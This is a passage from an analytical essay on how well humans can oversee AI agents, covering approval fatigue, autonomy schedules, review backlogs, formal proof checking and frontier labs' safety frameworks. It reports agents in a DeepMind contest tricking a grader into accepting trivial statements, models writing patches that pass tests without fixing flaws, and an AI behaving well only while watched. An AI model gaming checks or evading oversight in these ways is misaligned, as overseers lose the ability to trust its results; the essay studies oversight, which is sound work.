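Later work has mostly confirmed this. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from distractors about as well, but require more evidence before reporting one. Smaller studies tended to find a bigger shift in this threshold, so the average is probably somewhat inflated. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. Telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift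 larger, presumably because they were repeatedly told that there had been no target. Users get much the same feedback when a command they approved runs without trouble.

People are even more likely to miss extremely rare targets. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

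Some misses are motor errors. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that people speed up when targets are rare and often notice their mistake just after responding, so letting them correct their answers removes many of the errors. Letting people briefly take back an approval might therefore help with agents, but only if the action has not already run. Reading a command is quite different from scanning a cluttered image, so the percentages above may not transfer.

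### One harmful action in a thousand

Suppose agents request approval for 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The harm rate is invented, but the detection rates come from the experiments above.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| Volunteers in the 2005 baggage search, rare targets | 70 | 30 |
| Players of the baggage game, very rare targets | 27 | 73 |
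| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17 | 83 |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 14 | 86 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 95 |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 89 | 11 |

The approval rate alone reveals very little about safety. At a rate of 97%, people would refuse 3,000 of these actions, thirty times the number of harmful ones. They could still approve 86 of the 100 harmful actions if nearly all of the refusals fell on harmless requests.

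Scale is also a problem for the classifier. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents took 100 risky actions a day at the same harm rate, they would take 3,000 harmful actions daily, and a gate that stops 89% of them would let about 330 through. Most of those would probably do little lasting damage, but a company that relies on such a gate also needs backups, limited access rights and a way to detect what gets through.

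### Mass approval at Cigna

Reviews can fail because users are tired, but also because an organisation designs them so that nobody has time to do them. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to reject claims. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm flagged claims where the test or procedure did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

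That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said that manual review would have required hiring many more doctors, and that the list only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

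Cigna very likely knew what was happening, because its medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Patients rarely challenged errors, and the company expected only 5% of them to appeal. One who did, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, got his $350 blood test paid for after an outside doctor reviewed his records and found the test medically necessary.

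A frontier company could end up in a similar position without intending to deceive anyone if it promised human approval of its agents' work but assigned too few reviewers and measured them by how quickly they cleared the queue.

### Whether human oversight rules can do harm

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those used in courts and child welfare. He found that few cited evidence that people could provide this oversight, and that most research suggests they can't do it reliably.

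He then argues that a rule that permits a risky system on condition that a person oversees it provides no protection if the person can't do so. Officials feel safe using an algorithm they might otherwise have rejected, and when it causes harm, the blame falls on the junior employee who approved the output rather than on the vendor or the agency's leaders. By the same reasoning, a company that would never let agents modify its training systems unsupervised might let them make modifications because "a human approves every change".

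A good reply to Green is that his evidence counts mainly against badly designed oversight. Users who approve commands with little scrutiny also reject 39% of plans, and a person with time, relevant knowledge and few decisions to make may do much better than a judge glancing at a risk score. Anthropic's testers did stop 143 dangerous commands, which suggests that a weak check is better than none, but this doesn't answer Green if the check is what persuaded the company to run the agents.

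Green could accept most of that. He wants agencies to show, with evidence, that a proposed form of human oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit the case for public approval, not to abandon oversight. The remaining disagreement is over who carries the burden of proof, and he seems right about that, because the effort of testing a review gate is small compared with the harm from trusting one that doesn't work. Public approval suits a government agency better than a private laboratory, where a regulator or an auditor would have to give approval instead.

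Anthropic ran roughly the test that Green asks for. It found that having humans approve individual commands hardly worked, so it automated those approvals. Green's scheme would also allow withholding the work from the automated system until an adequate check exists.

### Scales of autonomy

Between approving everything and approving nothing, a company can widen an agent's freedom in steps. Engineers have used graded scales of automation for decades, starting with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea vehicles, as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

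1. As an operator, the user directs every action.
2. As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for something risky.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the logs and press an emergency stop.

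Epoch AI's scale of research automation measures how much of the work AI does, while Feng and colleagues' scale measures the person's role. An agent could do nearly all of a project at level 4 or level 5 on their scale, with very different amounts of human control. Permission prompts belong at level 4, but Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless approvals" at that level.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates what an agent may do from how independently it may do it. At the lowest level of independence, an agent may only observe, and at the next it may make recommendations. Above those, it may act after a person approves, then act alone within set limits, and finally delegate some of its authority to other agents. A company using this distinction could let an agent launch small experiments alone but require approval for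 large training runs. Delegation belongs at the highest level because it can multiply the number of actions nobody checks.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Scales like these describe the steps but not when to move from one to the next. Medicine offers an example of a schedule that does. In October 2026, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first-time prescriptions for acne. The pilot has three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards each day. In the third, physicians check a sample once a week.

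The limits on the task matter as much as the schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the pilot covers only adults and topical treatments, excludes severe acne, and ends after a year. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks whether the system needs federal approval as a medical device, which a state can't waive.

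If a reviewer finds no serious errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. A clean record with 100 patients therefore rules out error rates above about 3%, and one with 500 patients rules out rates above 0.6%. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in a thousand, Nolla would need about 3,000 clean cases. The pilot's numbers are reasonable for acne cream, where mistakes are usually mild and visible.

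In the last stage, reviewers are good at detecting common problems but take a long time to find rare ones. If physicians sampled 50 prescriptions a week and one in a thousand contained a serious error, they would come across one every 20 weeks on average.

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions and must qualify for more autonomy separately in each drug class. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class and about 10% at random after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Hooper Lundy recounts that Utah's medical licensing board objected to the programme, arguing that it was best placed to judge patient safety. The state's AI policy office, whose job is to encourage such pilots, declined to suspend it.

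### What a schedule for AI research would need

AI research has an advantage over medicine here because agents at a large company could complete 3,000 comparable tasks in days. But someone would have to examine those tasks properly, and human reviewers are already short of time.

The company would first have to divide research into categories comparable to drug classes. Fixing a bug in an internal tool, filtering training data, changing a reward signal and launching a training run would each need a separate record. Utah could list every treatment that Nolla's AI may choose, but research is open-ended, so a company would more likely have to limit an agent's computing power and the data and systems it may access.

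The reviewers would also need to learn whether the agent had been right. Acne gets better or worse within months, but a subtle flaw in training data might surface only after the company has trained a new model on the data, if at all. A long run of tasks without known errors would then be weak evidence that the agent was right. A cautious schedule for such work would keep requiring approval until better evidence came in, however good the early results looked.

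An agent's early record can also overstate its reliability because people hand over the easy tasks first. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If its first 1,000 tasks include 980 easy and 20 hard ones, it will fail about twice, a success rate of 99.8%. If the company then gives it only hard tasks, its failure rate will be about 25 times higher than in those first 1,000 tasks.

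Other differences make the extrapolation less reliable. Thousands of copies of one model can repeat the same mistake at once, so their errors are not independent and the 3 ÷ *n* rule makes the models look safer than the evidence supports. Companies also replace their models every few months and must decide whether each new model keeps its predecessor's privileges. A strict schedule would return it to the first stage. An AI that was trying to gain more freedom, and could tell when people were checking, would have reason to behave well until they stopped. Clean cases from the checked stage cannot rule this out, however many there are, so the later stages would need unannounced checks as well as reviews of a sample of ordinary work.

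Finally, the schedule would need someone outside the research team to approve each increase in autonomy, and a rule for reducing it again. Anthropic's study of its users found that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. That may well be true, but any team in a hurry would use the same argument to justify skipping a stage.

### Keeping approval real

The simplest proposal is to ask people for approval less often, and about things that matter more. The evidence for this is indirect but consistent. Testers got worse as prompts accumulated, and users scrutinised plans much more than commands. The rarity effect is another reason to expect this to work. Given its error rates, Anthropic's March classifier would block about 83 of the harmful actions and 400 of the harmless ones in the same set of 100,000. If a person reviewed only those 483, about one in six would be harmful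 instead of one in a thousand. But the person would never see the 17 harmful actions that the classifier missed.

Experiments directly support planting test errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar ones, with extra trials containing known targets mixed in. Detection of the real targets rose in all four experiments. In the last, students found 78.9% of the kind of target that appeared often in the extra trials, up from 70.5% without those trials. For the kind that seldom appeared in them, detection went from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

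Planted errors mostly help people find errors of the same kind. A company could plant leaked passwords or deleted files, but it can't plant a form of sabotage that nobody has thought of. Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that showed screeners fictitious weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Planted errors would be worth using even if they did nothing for attention, because they let a company measure how much reviewers miss.

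*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier studies by Wolfe's group, neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having them work in pairs raised detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and those also increased false alarms. Other studies of paired readers have had more encouraging results. The result on slower responses suggests that controls that give reviewers more time won't necessarily make them look harder.

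Incentives seem to help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them earned a larger reward, although rarity affected their performance more than reward did. A company could pay reviewers for catching planted errors, whereas Cigna's scorecards counted the number of cases cleared.

The case for requiring reviewers to explain an approval in their own words rests more on reasoning than on data. The requirement would prevent one-second approvals and give auditors explanations to test, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. It would also slow every decision, and reviewers in a hurry could ask an AI to write the explanation. It probably makes sense only for a few decisions, such as launching a large training run.

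Refusal rates are easy to track, but setting a target for them would encourage reviewers to refuse requests at random. The rates become informative when combined with how often reviewers catch planted errors and how long they spend on each decision. A reviewer who refuses 3% of real requests and 90% of planted ones is probably paying attention, but one who refuses 3% of both is not. Software can log all of this, so a company that wanted to prove its reviewers actually check requests could give an outside auditor the time stamps and let the auditor choose the planted errors.

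## Where AI output has already outrun human checkers

Planted errors and time stamps can show whether reviewers are paying attention, but even attentive reviewers may receive more work than they can examine. In 2026 this happened to volunteers who screen scientific papers and people who check reports of software flaws. In mathematics, computers checked AI's proofs instead of people, with one great success and one quick failure.

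### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is original research of scholarly interest, but they don't check whether its results are right. Even this light screening has become too much for them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

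Before AI, people could write only so many papers a month, and arXiv's moderators slowed down the rare submitter who far exceeded the norm. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three in progress at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying other people's by days or weeks. Before setting these limits, arXiv had tried narrower measures, such as requiring an established author to endorse each new author.

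Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Growth averaged nearly 3% a month over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed the increase a little, but one month is too short to tell.

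A cap per person doesn't limit total submissions, because the number of people submitting can grow and most of them were never near the cap. About 20,200 people sending two papers each could have produced all of September's submissions without breaking the new rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send five papers a month and everyone else sends one or two, for another 36,000. Limiting the first group to two papers each cuts the total from 41,000 to 38,000. If new authors then raise the second group's output by 9%, the total passes 41,000 again. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects co-authors in large collaborations to take turns submitting.

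The cap does share out moderators' time more fairly, which was one of its aims. Boboris also calls it a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools. SocArXiv, a smaller archive, has already used a delay this way. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers on AI topics, and a subcommittee took about three months to write a policy for them, according to SocArXiv's director, Cohen (2026). SocArXiv also hoped that authors would take their papers elsewhere, so the pause probably moved some of the load to other archives.

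Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' spare time rather than on how much science people do. She adds that rejected papers count towards the limit. The limit harms science by making productive researchers wait even if their papers are good. But advocates of pacing want roughly the same arrangement for AI research, with the pace of work tied to the capacity to check it.

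### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in important software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. Outside security firms try to reproduce the flaws, and Anthropic then reports the real ones to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

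By November 2, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, and the six firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The firms confirmed 94% of the reviewed candidates as real. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step.

The May figures come from Openwall's saved copy of the dashboard's text (2026) and from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

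| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |

People sped up, and the number of patched flaws grew more than sixfold while the number of candidates grew by about two-thirds. But the models still found 28 new candidates for every flaw that maintainers patched. Some of those candidates will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, and someone has to check them to find out which.

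VulnCheck's figures look worse, but they come from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which seems to lag behind the dashboard. VulnCheck counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. VulnCheck also said that Anthropic had recorded 15 more fixes since September while adding nearly 12,000 findings. That comparison is misleading, because the dashboard recorded 208 new patches over roughly the same two months, on top of the 421 that Garrity (2026) reports for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Cornelißen also concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading. Even with the higher figure, the models found about 57 candidates for every patch in that period, so the gap was widening.

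Anthropic has responded partly by passing the checking on to maintainers. Of the flaws it had reported by November, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an independent check. In October it announced a free scanning service for projects that sign up, and it says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is still limited by its human capacity to validate findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the service's 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. These results don't contradict the firms' 94%, because the firms also count real bugs that are already known or that a project doesn't intend to fix. But they mean that busy maintainers now do sorting that the firms used to do for them.

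Reviewers with a long queue need to check the most important items first, but Claude's severity ratings give them little help because they put nearly everything at the top. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude called 91.5% critical or high severity, while maintainers called only 51.3% that. Duplicates also waste reviewers' time. The ledger listed two in September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck attributes the duplicates to the delay, since other people may find a flaw while it waits in the queue, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many were duplicates of Anthropic's own findings.

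AI could also write the patches, but that work needs checking too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to fix six complex flaws, and few of the fixes were complete. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. A reviewer who saw only the test results would have approved some of those patches. The six flaws were unusually hard, however, and stronger models have come out since.

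### A proof that nobody had to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks.

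Even at 40 minutes per 1,000 lines, a fast pace for reviewing ordinary code, one person would need about 11,300 hours to read the long version. That is more than five years of full-time work, and mathematics usually takes longer to read than code. The short version would take about 51 hours at the same rate.

Lean makes reading a proof unnecessary because its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. People still have to trust the kernel and confirm that the theorem it checked is the one they care about. Mathematicians had done much of that work in advance for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the relevant functions were defined and a formal statement of the hypothesis was written for Lean's shared library. A person can compare a short statement and its definitions with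 the textbook version, however long the proof is.

The certificate establishes that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't show why. Mathematicians who understood why could explain the main ideas, say which steps are essential and use the method on other problems. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof may have been certified before any person had followed all of it. Mathematicians can take as long as they like to study it, because the theorem will stay true, and the shorter version should make that easier.

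Other major results have also come with full Lean versions. One, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), is OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

### How much AI research a computer could check

Formal checking needs an exact statement of what to prove, and some parts of AI research have one. For example, an engineer could try to prove that a faster program always gives the same output as the one it replaces, or that a set of access rules never lets an agent reach certain data.

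Amazon's cloud business already does something similar with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove that the model has certain security properties, and test it against the software that customers use. The proofs hold for every case in the model, but the evidence that the real software matches the model comes only from testing.

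Most claims in AI research are about what happens when someone trains a model. No proof can establish that a new mix of data will make a model better at mathematics, because that depends on the data and on the world. Nobody has an exact mathematical statement of "this model will not sabotage research" either. Of the phases of work that Epoch AI distinguishes, formal proof could cover part of building and some of analysing, but it could not establish which experiments are worth running or whether a model is fit for use. Formal proof could therefore probably check only a small share of AI research, even if AI makes proofs easy to produce.

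Not understanding a result is also more dangerous in AI research than in mathematics. People can safely use a theorem without following its proof, because the proof establishes only what the theorem states. A trained model can do many things that nobody specified, and a proof that the training program ran correctly would not reveal them.

### The contest that collapsed in 27 minutes

In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes a simulated conference that six Google DeepMind researchers set up to see how a large group of AI agents would collaborate on mathematics. The 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with its own mathematical persona and isolated workspace, and had 71 conjectures to prove in Lean. They could use a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a solution, the system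 added it to the library for every agent to study. The instructions forbade cheating, but only the grader enforced that rule.

In the first 57 minutes the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then a stuck agent found a way to make the grader accept trivial statements in place of the real conjectures. The grader put the result in the library, other agents copied the method, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. The failure was in the separate program that decided whether an agent had proved the right statement, not in Lean's rules of proof.

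Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), an analyst's essay, describes a contest in which fourteen AI agents cheated. About a quarter of the group, more than had cheated, audited solutions, boycotted the contest or filed complaints. One sent the organisers a technical report with a proposed fix. The researchers read the complaints only after the contest ended, and the essay treats this as a warning about oversight inside companies.

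The sudden rise in the scoring rate was a warning sign. The agents had been clearing a problem about every 90 seconds, and after the cheat appeared they cleared one about every 48 seconds. The remaining problems were presumably harder, so progress should have slowed. An automatic rule that paused the contest after a sudden speedup could have given the researchers time to investigate. It would also have interrupted genuine breakthroughs, but a short pause does little harm.

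This was a single run, and the researchers had not designed it to measure how often agents cheat. The 14% figure is therefore weak evidence of how other models would behave.

### What carries over to a company's own research

A company that limited each of its agents to two experiments a day would have arXiv's problem, because it could run more agents. But the company owns the agents and the hardware, so it can also limit the total number of experiments. arXiv can't limit total submissions while anyone with an endorsement may submit. The company might not keep such a limit, though, because it hopes that an extra experiment will put it ahead of its rivals, whereas arXiv gains little from an extra paper.

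The experience with software flaws carries over more directly. AI made flaws easier to find, and work piled up at the security firms. When Anthropic sent reports without going through the firms, maintainers had to do more of the checking. A company that automates its experiments should expect a similar queue at whichever step people still do, and hiring more reviewers may only move the queue to another step. But the company can tell its agents to stop until reviewers catch up, which gives it more control than Anthropic has over volunteers at 680 projects. It also has more reason to stop its agents because, unlike a flaw report that stays in a queue, an unchecked research result can go into the next model, which then helps produce more results.

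Companies have shared codebases that resemble the contest's library, so a way of fooling an evaluation could spread among their agents too. Experiments often take hours or days, which gives people more time to notice the trick. Anthropic also has automated monitors that check agents' actions before they run, whereas the grader was the only barrier in the contest. But the cheating was easy to see in hindsight because the contest had only 71 problems and the agents ran out of them. Research has no fixed list of problems, and a false improvement could look like ordinary progress for months.

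Two simple changes would have helped in the contest and would probably help in a company. The system could have held each accepted solution for an hour before sharing it. This would have kept the cheat out of the library for the whole 27 minutes, though agents could still have described it in messages. The system could also have stopped accepting solutions once several agents reported the same fault. Agents might trigger this stop by mistake, or deliberately to obstruct work they were meant to help with, so a person would need to be available to investigate and restart the system.

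## Company promises to stop at a danger threshold

The largest AI companies have published promises about when they would stop work on a frontier model, which could mean losing their lead. The promises appear in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities that a model might acquire. Each ability has a capability threshold, the level at which the company should have stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies wrote them voluntarily, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks became a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

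### Where the lines are

All three frameworks have a threshold for a model's ability to do AI research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company said it would revise the document. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

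| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or automation has doubled the pace of AI progress | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost, or has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
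| What must happen | A published risk analysis, sometimes with outside review, and a delay only if rivals meet certain conditions | Development halts until the company has specified good enough safeguards | A review of the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated safety officer, sometimes with the board | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
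| Internal use | Risk reports cover the most capable internal models | The halt applies whether or not the company plans a release | The review covers large-scale internal use as well as release |

OpenAI calls this threshold "Critical". It also has a lower threshold, "High", which a model reaches when it helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it, but can keep developing it in the meantime.

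The test based on the speed of progress could give warning too late. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speedup is a new generation of models in four weeks, so if the company waited three months to confirm that the speedup would last, it could build three more generations in the meantime. The other test, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning. However, the online critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never explains how such a system differs from today's models, which already beat people at some narrow tasks. It adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

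Anthropic defines doubled progress as two normal years of progress in one. If companies normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold, so doubled progress would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because other things also limit progress.

In July Anthropic added to its doubling test a requirement that the overall rate of progress rise. If a chip shortage would have halved progress but AI systems doing research brought it back to its old rate, half the progress would depend on AI, yet the test would not be met. Anthropic reasons that the shortage might continue to offset the speedup, so progress would not accelerate out of control. That is a fair point about speed, but people could lose their understanding of the research just as quickly in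 a year of ordinary progress.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled does not show whether Anthropic's models have crossed the present threshold, because METR measured well-specified tasks and the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole.

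### When Anthropic would have to delay

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy lists safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and separately lists recommendations for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and testing its models' alignment. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if other developers do not. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even its most privileged employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves.

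Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument. Anthropic must then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

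These promises do not cover the case where a rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but does not commit to doing so. A dangerous period could plausibly involve a close race with at least one careless company, so the promise to delay may not apply when it matters most. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

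The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the decision. This makes the competition argument harder to use than others, but all the approvers are part of Anthropic's own governance.

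Internal models also get less protection than released ones. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model it considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports, including, at a minimum, any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model can keep doing research during those 30 days, and AI agents work fast enough to do a lot of research in that time.

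### How the promises loosened

Anthropic's 2023 policy was much closer to a promise to stop. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 still required the company to have safeguards in place before even storing a model past a threshold.

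Anthropic also made smaller revisions. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing. Under the same revision, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In May 2025 the company decided that its next security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant danger was misuse by large numbers of people, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. Eight days later it applied the standard to a new model for the first time.

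The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with the present arrangement. It argued that total risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said lists of required controls had proved too rigid for future models whose risks nobody could yet specify.

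OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had earlier promised not to release anything above medium risk. Some experts praised the company for publishing its rules, and others objected to the changes.

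Google DeepMind had included a similar condition in February 2025, when it said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

These clauses can reinforce each other. Suppose company A has strong safeguards, B has moderate ones and C has almost none. Under a rule like OpenAI's, A may weaken its safeguards when C releases a dangerous model, as long as they remain stronger than C's. B may do the same if it has the same rule. If both do, A and B will be less careful and C will not have improved, though no company will have broken its promise. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

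### How much of this was commercial pressure

The companies cited competition when they explained why they loosened their promises. The documents do not show that a lost customer, an investor or a revenue target led to any particular change. Anthropic argues that falling behind would leave AI development to less careful companies. Someone who cared only about safety could accept that argument, but acting on it also protects revenue, so outsiders cannot easily tell the motives apart.

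Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after saying that it could barely rule out having crossed its research threshold, and just as the policy was about to become much harder to follow. The timing invites suspicion, but nothing published shows that the coming difficulty caused the change. A company that expected to be unable to keep a promise, whether for lack of time, money or technical solutions, would have good reason to revise it publicly before breaking it.

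Reports about staff are also only suggestive. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even if the report is right, the company could have moved the work elsewhere.

There is also evidence on the other side. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave much more attention to the risk of misaligned models inside the company than its predecessor did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, welcomed this change but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

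Critics have two main replies to the competition argument. One is that a careful company can make the race worse by taking part. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this case in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responding to Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that Anthropic can set a good example and create market pressure for others to follow it. He argues that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that it could set the same example from second place. The example seems to influence rivals in some ways. Amodei reports that other companies take more interest in a safety practice when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. But this works best when the practice is a small burden compared with the benefit of hiring good researchers, which isn't true of a long pause.

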